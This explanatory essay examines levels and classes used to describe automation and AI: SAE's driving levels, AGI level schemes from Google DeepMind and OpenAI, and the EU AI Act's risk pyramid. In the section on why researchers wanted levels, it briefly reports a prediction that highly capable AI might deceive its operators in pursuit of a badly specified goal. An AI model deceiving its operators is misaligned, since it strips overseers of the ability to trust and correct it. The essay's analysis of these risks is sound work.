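Seppelt and colleagues also tried to improve on SAE's terms for consumers by writing three sets of replacements with plainer definitions. Of the respondents, 111 saw SAE's terms and definitions and 181 saw one of the replacement sets. The researchers compared the best-scoring replacement for each type with SAE's version, which gave the replacements an advantage. Even so, only two replacements did significantly better than SAE's terms: "Assisted Driving" for Level 1 and "Self-Driving Test Vehicle" for Level 3. The replacements for Levels 0 and 4 did significantly worse.

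The replacement for Level 4, "Conditional Self-Driving", scored 1.62, which is worse than guessing. Its definition described a car that performs the whole driving task in limited conditions, such as on highways. Some respondents may have ticked the tasks they would still have to do outside those conditions. If so, they understood the car better than their scores suggest, and the question did not separate their role from the operational design domain.

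Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That would be clearer at Levels 2 and 4, but Level 3 fits awkwardly because the person can stop watching the road but must still take over on request. The survey didn't test the level numbers without definitions, so people who hear only "Level 3" on the news probably know less than the respondents did. The researchers recruited people through notices and websites, so the results may not hold for drivers in general, especially younger ones.

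When people describe a system they have just used, they mention more than roles. Novakazi and colleagues, some of whom worked for Volvo or studied its cars, took 20 drivers through the San Francisco Bay Area in 2019. The participants believed they were trying a Level 2 system and a Level 4 system for traffic jams, but a person was driving from hidden controls in the back seat. When they later explained the difference, about half of their statements concerned the driver, including how much attention each system demanded. They also talked about the car's abilities and about the roads and traffic in which each system worked. Those conditions are the system's domain, which the level number doesn't include.

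Most drivers encounter a system's brand name before its level. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers across the United States about the names of five Level 2 systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published the survey. Each driver heard two of the names and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. More drivers judged each activity safe under the name "Autopilot" than under any other name. All five systems required the same supervision, so the level could not explain the difference. Few respondents had experience with such systems, so the survey is mainly evidence about first impressions.

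Drivers in the United States do not seem to assume that a higher level of automation is safer. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in April 2026, draws on annual surveys of roughly 2,000 drivers. When asked which level they would feel safest having in their own car, drivers most often chose Levels 2 and 3 and least often chose Level 5. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 81 per cent were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 5, compared with 47 per cent at Level 2.

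These figures show attitudes more than understanding. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels, and the analysis excluded those who still reported little understanding. That respondents felt safest at Level 2 also doesn't show that they understood it, since its safety depends on the driver watching the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that some drivers do other tasks while using such systems.

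### The defence that engineers wrote it for engineers

Engineers can answer much of this criticism by saying that they never designed J3016 to do what its critics want. They needed common terms, and the standard supplied them. Two companies that describe a feature as Level 3 agree that somebody must be ready to take over, even if their sensors and software have nothing in common. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE's report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how this shared vocabulary first helped technical work and later expanded to cover human roles. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair likened the standard to a constitution, with other groups writing more detailed definitions that fit it.

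The document also warns against many of the mistakes people make with it. It rejects fractional levels such as "Level 2.5", and it discourages the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to one with a little automation. It also makes clear that a level is not a safety rating.

But SAE didn't write only for those readers. One of the standard's principles is that it should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) announced a chart to simplify the levels for consumers. An SAE director explained that the committee wanted to show how features at each level relate to consumers' "increased safety and convenience". Consumers could reasonably conclude from this that the levels were related to safety.

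J3016 has little force in advertising. The standard is voluntary, so SAE can discourage a term but can't stop a company from using it. Carmakers sell Level 2 systems under the names Autopilot, Super Cruise and BlueCruise, which don't make clear who has to watch the road. The level would clarify this for buyers if they saw it and knew what it meant.

In Streetsblog USA's *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised a survey by the research firm J.D. Power and two partners, one of them a group at MIT. The survey asked drivers to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and accepted a description of Level 4 as correct. SAE reserves "full" automation for Level 5 and doesn't use "self-driving" at all. Koopman argued that ordinary drivers have little hope of learning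 the terms if even this team got them wrong. He proposed a scheme based on what the person in the car is responsible for.

Lawmakers have better reason than advertisers to use J3016, since they often need to know whether a person or a system is driving. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation had adopted the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles. Some states define an "autonomous" vehicle roughly as one with a system at Level 3 or above. Official usage can be imprecise too, as when a California State Assembly paper mentions a permit for "a level three AV", although the level belongs to a feature and not to the vehicle. The error is probably harmless, because the paper immediately adds that a human operator is necessary.

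A more serious problem arises when legal duties begin at Level 3, because the company that must bear them also assigns the level. Koopman describes a "level two loophole", in which a company testing a more automated system puts a person behind the wheel and claims that the system is only Level 2. SAE rejects that reasoning and treats a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even during tests with a safety driver, as on the freeways where Waymo was still testing with specialists at the wheel in November 2026. But a regulator who suspects a false claim of Level 2 has to find out what the company intends to build, because a road test can't settle the matter.

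## Levels on the way to artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, but researchers disagree on the details. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions leave out economic value and require an educated adult's range of mental abilities. So two people can agree on everything a model does but disagree on whether it is AGI.

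Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tried to use levels instead of asking whether a system is or isn't artificial general intelligence. Google DeepMind's scheme is modeled on the driving levels, but unlike them it ranks how well a system performs. OpenAI's is a list of five stages that the company shared with its staff in 2024. Unlike the capability thresholds in company safety policies, neither scheme requires anyone to act when a system reaches a level. The schemes instead influence how people describe progress and what they expect next.

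### Google DeepMind's table

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by both their performance compared with people and their scope. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. The examples below come from the June 2024 version.

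| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, which makes images | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
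| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; the name would be artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A percentile ranks the system among those people but doesn't show how far apart their abilities are. Nearly everyone who can copy out a telephone number does it almost perfectly, so a tiny improvement could lift a system from below the median to the 99th percentile, while the same rise in proving theorems would take an enormous improvement. Level 5, "Superhuman", also has no upper limit, like Category 5 on the hurricane scale. The chess program Stockfish would be at Level 5 whether it barely beat the world champion or won every game.

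The general column is harder to apply because Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks count or how many a system has to master. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, and they hesitate to set a threshold such as 90 per cent.

Any such rule can produce odd rankings. Suppose a general system had to meet a level's standard on 90 of 100 tasks. System D performs at the 99th percentile on 85 tasks and at the 40th on the other 15. System E performs at the 51st percentile on 95 tasks and at the 40th on the other five. E is rated Competent and D only Emerging, even though D is far better at 85 of the tasks. E's level is useful for showing that it has few weak spots, but D is the better choice for a buyer who needs one of those 85 tasks.

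The division into narrow and general is also coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer graded levels of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), there are five levels, based on the breadth of tasks that a system has mastered. Such levels can distinguish a system that handles a dozen tasks from one that handles hundreds.

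A system may also perform below its level in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, even though it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers. But they add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write the instructions that bring out its best work.

### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate how much a system does on its own separately from how well it does it, using six levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people work without AI. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for small parts of a job, like an app that translates a street sign. At Level 2, it is a consultant, which might summarise documents when someone asks. At Level 3, it is an equal collaborator, and at Level 4, it is an "expert" that leads the work while a person gives guidance. At Level 5, it is an agent that works fully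 on its own.

Better performance makes higher autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose the level of autonomy, and they may have good reasons to choose a low one. A learner driver, for example, needs a car that doesn't drive itself. Because autonomy has its own scale, a reader can see when a very capable system is working under close control.

Both scales have a level called "expert", so a headline about "expert-level AI" could refer to either. An "expert" on the first scale outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults, while an "expert" on the second takes the lead in working with a person.

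### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own levels for tracking progress towards human-level AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the definitions from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
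4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second. Goldman reports that a system at the second level would be able to do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools.

Goldman pointed out that AGI itself is not on the list. It might arrive at the innovators level, the organisations level or some unannounced sixth level. The omission mattered commercially because OpenAI's licensing terms with Microsoft at the time did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had attained it. Microsoft could not have used a model's Level 4 classification to determine whether its licence covered that model.

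The five entries on OpenAI's list also describe different kinds of thing. Conversation is a way of using a system, while human-level problem-solving is a standard of difficulty. Taking actions is a mode of working, invention is a result, and the work of an organisation is an amount and mix of work. No single quantity increases from one stage to the next, as performance does in the DeepMind table.

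The order of the levels is doubtful. Many organisations, including many shops and taxi firms, have no inventors and nobody with a doctorate. An AI could in principle run one of them without being able to invent anything, which would put it at Level 5 but not Level 4. Another AI might have original ideas but be unable to work alone for several days, which would make it a better innovator than agent. The last level may also already describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI, because a system that did all the work of a large company would exceed what any one person can do.

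### How both schemes became ladders

Press accounts made the two schemes look more alike than they are. Goldman called Google DeepMind's scheme "a very different ladder of AI progress" and listed its five performance levels, but left out the narrow column. She wrote that the researchers had emphasised that no level beyond "emerging" had yet been achieved, which was true only of general systems. The researchers had put AlphaFold at the top of the narrow column, so a Fortune reader would not have learned that AI already outperformed every human at some tasks.

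Axios described OpenAI's list as a "ladder" and Google DeepMind's as another five-level breakdown, and said neither company's five levels mentioned the possibility of AI acting on its own initiative. That is true of Google DeepMind's five performance levels, but the same paper has a separate scale for autonomy. OpenAI's third stage, systems that take actions, also comes close to the idea.

*AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions both performance and generality but introduces the scheme as "milestones on the road from calculator to superintelligence". Calculators and superintelligence are in opposite corners of the table, and many routes lead from one to the other. AlphaFold reached the top of the narrow column, while ChatGPT became general when its performance was still Emerging. Presenting the levels as a single road hides the difference between progress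 in performance and progress in generality.

The journalists had some encouragement, since the researchers used the phrase "path to AGI" in their title and OpenAI numbered its stages from 1 to 5. Axios was also right to be sceptical of the new labels. It suggested that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI, in which case the companies had only replaced one vague term with several.

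### Do abilities arrive in order?

OpenAI's list has been a fairly accurate forecast of the order in which new kinds of AI products would begin to appear. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, two months after the Bloomberg report, and agents that browse the web and write software followed in 2025. AI systems produced major new results in mathematics in 2026.

Evidence from late 2026 goes against the common assumption that a system at the fourth level has mastered the third. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, covers the company's use of coding agents in its own research. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, which means watching for trouble while a new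 model learns, but at only 25 per cent of the work of writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the last result as a failure rate of 75 per cent.

All of this is work for agents, the third stage. A research manager who knew only that the company had reached Level 3 could not tell which jobs to hand over. Even the 46 per cent average would be a poor guide to either of these.

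That same October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found the proof with Claude.

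These results belong to the fourth stage by any reasonable reading, yet agents at the time still failed at three-quarters of the tasks in one ordinary kind of programming. The model that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts may not be the one behind its research agents, so this isn't a clean test of a single system. But the comparison does show how poorly a task's difficulty for people predicts its difficulty for AI. A competent engineer can write serving code, while mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

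Whether AI has reached the fourth stage also depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The mathematics easily meets the reported wording, AI that can "aid in invention", but a stricter reader might expect an innovator to carry out a whole programme of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test.

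Morris and colleagues expected abilities to be uneven. They wrote that an Emerging AGI might already perform at Level 2 or even Level 3 on some tasks, and that progress between levels might speed up or slow down. They also warned that a system could be hazardous if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Uneven ability is therefore a more serious objection to OpenAI's list, and to the press versions of both schemes, than to the original table. But assigning a general system a single level on that table still hides how much its abilities vary.

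### Why the researchers wanted levels

Morris and colleagues gave practical reasons for dividing AGI into levels. If AGI is a single threshold, there is little to say about a system except that it hasn't crossed it, and policymakers may neglect risks that arise earlier. The levels were meant to give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

"Levels of AGI" links different risks to different parts of its scale. Below the Expert level, it attributes most of the expected danger to people misusing AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert, widespread job losses become more likely, but the AI probably makes fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks. At Virtuoso and above, a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Some dangers shrink as others appear, so risk doesn't simply grow from level to level.

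The account is a set of predictions, which are weaker when a model's abilities are uneven. A model could be mediocre overall but extremely good at one dangerous task. OpenAI concluded that Astra's hacking ability was Critical without having to decide whether Astra was a Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and suggested that a future AGI test should include the dangerous abilities that Anthropic's safety levels track. The overall level would then be useful for discussing broad changes such as job losses, and the results for each dangerous ability would be useful for deciding on safeguards.

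### Profiles instead of levels

If abilities are uneven, another option is to report each one separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The division follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

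| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten scores did not change. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn new things and keep them. Someone choosing a model to work as an assistant for months would need to know that, but could not learn it from the label "Emerging" or the total of 57 per cent.

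Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless add up the points for ten abilities, each worth 10, so strengths in some can again hide weaknesses in others. A system with 9 points for every ability scores 90, and so does one with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the equal weights, to favour breadth.

The scores also stop at the level of an educated person. GPT-5 already scored full marks in mathematics, because the tasks go no further than subjects such as calculus and probability. The AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher. Google DeepMind's levels can at least show that a system outperforms the best humans, though not by how much.

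Google DeepMind has since proposed its own profile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and two others from the 2023 paper. The profile covers ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, learning, attention and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each faculty.

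The 2023 table compares systems with adults who have the skill in question, but Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Most people in that sample can't program, so a system could understand code better than nine out of ten of them and still be worse at it than an ordinary programmer. A given percentile can therefore be much easier to reach in the newer scheme, and a reader who compares the two schemes without checking the samples would mistake this difference for progress.

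Burnell and colleagues describe three sample profiles without adding the faculties into a single score: below the human median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. These look rather like levels, except that a system's weakest faculty determines which profile fits, so brilliance at mathematics can't make up for a poor memory.

However, much of the measuring has not been done. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A profile of abilities also leaves out how willing a system is to take risks, which they want testers to measure separately. And ten percentiles with ten margins of error are much harder to take in than one word. Patients often ignore unfamiliar numbers, and busy legislators might do the same.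 A profile with a short verdict beside it would probably serve such readers better than either alone.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Google DeepMind's table uses "artificial superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms every human, a level no system had reached as of 2024. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, makes an almost identical name, "Super Intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI of any kind in official documents and communications. Compton (2026) reported the change in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

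The order changed the vocabulary, but existing legal definitions stayed as they were for the time being, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP. The president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Under the new usage, a federal agency that filters spam with AI is using Super Intelligence. However well the filter works, it is a narrow system and would fall far outside the general column of the table. Readers who see the term in a federal document from after September 2026 have to find out what the software does before they can judge how capable it is.

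## The European Union's risk pyramid

Unlike the levels of general intelligence, the classes in the European Union's AI Act have legal consequences. Many people know the Act through a drawing of a four-layer pyramid, from "minimal risk" at the bottom to "unacceptable risk" at the top. The drawing dates from 2021, three years before the final law, and doesn't match it well. Only one of the four names is a class in the Act's articles, and no layer covers the rules for the largest AI models.

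### Where the drawing came from

*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (Christakis and Karathanasis, 2024) points out that the EU's pyramid resembles an earlier German one. In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a group of experts that advised the federal government, proposed a five-level "criticality pyramid" that ranked algorithmic systems by their potential for harm. The commission recommended no special rules for the lowest level, where potential harm was negligible. For the second level, it suggested measures such as transparency duties and checks after release. The third level added approval before release, and the fourth added continuous supervision through a live connection to the regulator. For the fifth level, the commission recommended a complete or partial ban.

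The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, mentioned the five German levels in a February 2020 white paper but proposed only two classes. An AI application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sensitive sector, such as healthcare, and its particular use was likely to cause significant harm. A hospital's appointment system would usually not meet the second condition. Applications used in recruitment were an exception and would always be high-risk. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for all other applications.

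The draft law of April 2021 replaced the two classes with four. Commission officials explained them with a slide of a pyramid, and one copy comes from a webinar held two days after the draft appeared. Christakis and Karathanasis describe the pyramid as red for unacceptable risk, orange for high risk, yellow for low risk and green for minimal or no risk. It spread even though they could not find it among the Commission's official publications.

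The names of the pyramid's layers changed as it spread. In November 2021 the European Parliamentary Research Service published a "pyramid of risks" that called the bottom layer "low or minimal risk" and the layer above it "limited risk". "Low risk" therefore covered spam filters, which had no duties, in this version, but chatbots with transparency duties in the earlier one. "Limited" and "minimal" later became the usual names for the two layers.

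### Two messages in one shape

Christakis and Karathanasis find two messages in the pyramid's shape. Its height represents criticality, with both the possible harm and the strictness of the rules increasing towards the top. Its width represents the number of AI applications, most of which are near the base, where the Commission proposed light duties or none. The second message was politically useful because critics feared the law would hold back European companies.

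The widths of the pyramid's layers should not be taken literally. If the four layers of a flat triangle are equally tall, red takes up about 6 per cent of the area, orange 19 per cent, yellow 31 per cent and green 44 per cent, although the Commission said that green alone contained the majority. In a solid pyramid, the shares by volume are about 2, 11, 30 and 58 per cent. The layers also represent numbers of applications, not numbers of people, so a chatbot with a billion users takes up no more room than one with ten.

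Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the EU's classes with a British principle under which companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually draw this principle as an upside-down pyramid, in which width stands for severity and intolerable risks are at the top, the widest part. The EU's pyramid has the worst practices in its narrowest layer, so an engineer who knows the other diagram could easily misread it.

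### How much AI is high-risk

The size of the orange layer matters to companies because most of the Act's duties apply to systems in it. In its impact assessment for the 2021 draft, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. *Risk-Based Approach*, a commentary written during the negotiations, gives the estimate as 5 to 10 per cent and adds that the list of high-risk uses grew considerably afterwards.

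In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 real systems under the draft law. It put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent in the lower ones, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18 and 58 per cent.

The lower figure is not far from the Commission's, since 18 per cent of 106 is only 19 systems. The sample also came from business functions such as personnel and accounting, so it may not represent AI in general. The unclear cases are harder to dismiss because many concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety, where a high-risk classification is expensive. Lawmakers have since added an exemption for harmless systems in the listed areas, which probably lowers the high-risk share but also gives companies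 another condition to interpret.

### What the articles say

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), contains no pyramid. The law's articles use only one of the pyramid's four labels, "high-risk", to name a class. The word "unacceptable" appears in the recitals, which give the reasons for the law. Novelli and colleagues found three categories in the draft law and inferred a fourth from its lighter duties.

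| Layer in the drawing | Term in the articles | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | "Prohibited AI practices" (Article 5) | Ban | 2 February 2025, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High risk | "High-risk AI systems" (Article 6) | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
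| Limited risk | "Certain AI systems" (Article 50) | Telling people about the AI, or marking its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | None | Voluntary codes of conduct | No date |
| No layer | "General-purpose AI models" (Chapter V) | Documentation, with safety duties for models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

Some rules apply even to the bottom layer. Article 4 requires everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's class. Data protection and consumer law also apply.

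Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring (treating people badly because of unrelated or trivial behaviour) and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Some bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only under strict conditions, for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The same cameras and software can therefore be either banned or lawful but high-risk, depending on how police use them.

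A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through a product. If AI is a safety component of something like a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, it is high-risk when product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services and benefits
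6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that within these areas, only the specific uses on the list count as high-risk, and that the list is exhaustive. It includes software that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software that evaluates only companies, from their balance sheets, even though a wrong answer could bankrupt a firm and put its employees out of work.

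Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) also can't avoid that class by splitting the system into harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission treats the parts as one system if together they influence a decision on the list.

The European Commission's text of Article 6 exempts harmless systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance, reliability or behaviour, which most software that ranks individuals does.

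For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, providers check their own compliance, and only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessment. The "high-risk" label therefore doesn't show that an inspector has examined a system. AI in cars and aircraft can also be high-risk, but most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to it directly. Instead, transport legislation is supposed to adopt similar requirements.

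Article 50 adds transparency duties to the others. The provider of a system that talks to people must make sure they know it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that computers can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. These duties do not affect the high-risk requirements, and *Risk-Based Approach* notes that "limited risk" is not an exclusive group. The yellow layer therefore overlaps with the orange one, although the pyramid shows them as separate bands.

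### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

The rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The later dates were set by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The *Digital Omnibus* explains in its recitals that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

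Because of the delay, duties for the yellow layer took effect before those for the orange layer above it. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content. In December 2026, a customer-service chatbot in the yellow layer must therefore identify itself as AI, while a program in the orange layer that ranks job applications without telling applicants has no comparable duty yet.

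High-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements only once their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a program in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements that would apply to an identical program launched in January 2028. The exception is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

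The Omnibus also changed which systems are in the class. It excludes product components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It moves AI in machinery towards the arrangement for cars, and equivalent requirements are due in machinery law by August 2028. Providers that use the exemption for harmless systems must still register them, but with less information. Lawmakers kept this register because they considered it crucial for public accountability.

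Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that creates or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as "nudification" apps do. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

The older bans depend on what a system is for or how it affects people, but these two can also depend on its safeguards. Nobody may sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. A general image generator is also banned if it lacks reasonable and adequate protections and people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes. A deployer who bypasses the protections of a lawful generator to make such images also breaks the ban.

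This brings residual risk into the top layer, so the layer is more than a list of forbidden technologies. Two companies could offer equally capable image generators, one lawful and one prohibited, because they differ in their filters and their response to reported misuse.

### A recruitment chatbot

Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot that interviews job applicants by voice and ranks them. The firm builds it on another company's large general-purpose model, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers. Each of the three companies has different duties.

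Chapter V has applied to the model's maker since August 2025. The maker must document the model and give firms that build on it the information they need. If the model counts as having systemic risk, the maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties are the same whatever the supermarket or anyone else uses the model for.

The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, in the orange layer, because Annex III includes recruitment. It can't use the exemption, since ranking applicants involves profiling. From 2 December 2027 it will need a risk management system, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the chatbot, among other things. The product is also in the yellow layer, so the firm already has to make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine, and to mark the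 synthetic speech.

The supermarket is a deployer and will have fewer obligations. It must follow the firm's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the chatbot, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision. It doesn't have to show that the training data were suitable.

If the supermarket instead asks an ordinary office chatbot to rank the applicants, it becomes a provider and takes on the longer list of obligations, because it has given the tool a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker would normally have to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A personnel manager could make the supermarket a provider by writing one paragraph of instructions, without any code.

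The firm's chatbot is still high-risk if a manager approves every ranking. If one program transcribes the interviews and another scores them, the two together are still high-risk. A chatbot that only booked interview times would probably not be high-risk, because it would perform a narrow procedural task without evaluating anyone.

Suppose the firm adds a feature that infers from an applicant's voice whether they are happy or afraid. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met. Most of them clearly are, since someone is selling or using an AI system, the system infers emotions, and hiring a cashier is not a medical or safety purpose.

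The workplace condition is the doubtful one, since an applicant at home doesn't work for the supermarket yet. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a company that relied on the narrower reading would be taking a serious risk. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. For a large company, the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

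One feature therefore moves the chatbot from orange to red, and better documentation or a human reviewer can't move it back. The difference is especially large in December 2026, when a chatbot without the feature has only its transparency duties because the high-risk rules haven't started. A chatbot with the feature has been illegal since February 2025.

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) describes emotion recognition as either high-risk or prohibited, depending on the context. If a supermarket used it on customers who phone to complain, it would be high-risk, and the supermarket would have to tell the callers. Using it on the employees who answer those calls would be prohibited.

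Small technical differences can also change a system's tier. The law firm Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust among the emotions that the guidelines cover. Physical states such as pain or tiredness don't count. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot that guessed an applicant's mood from typed answers would fall outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk as a recruitment tool. Applicants might reasonably find it as intrusive as a system that analyzed their faces or voices.

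### Where "systemic risk" belongs

The general-purpose model in this example doesn't fit on the original pyramid, because the Commission drew it a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft classified systems by purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. During the negotiations, some people proposed putting all such models in the high-risk class. Opponents replied that most uses of ChatGPT, such as writing fiction, are harmless.

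Lawmakers settled on a separate category for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than a stated amount of computation. The category settled how the law treats these models, but it is hard to place in diagrams of the pyramid.

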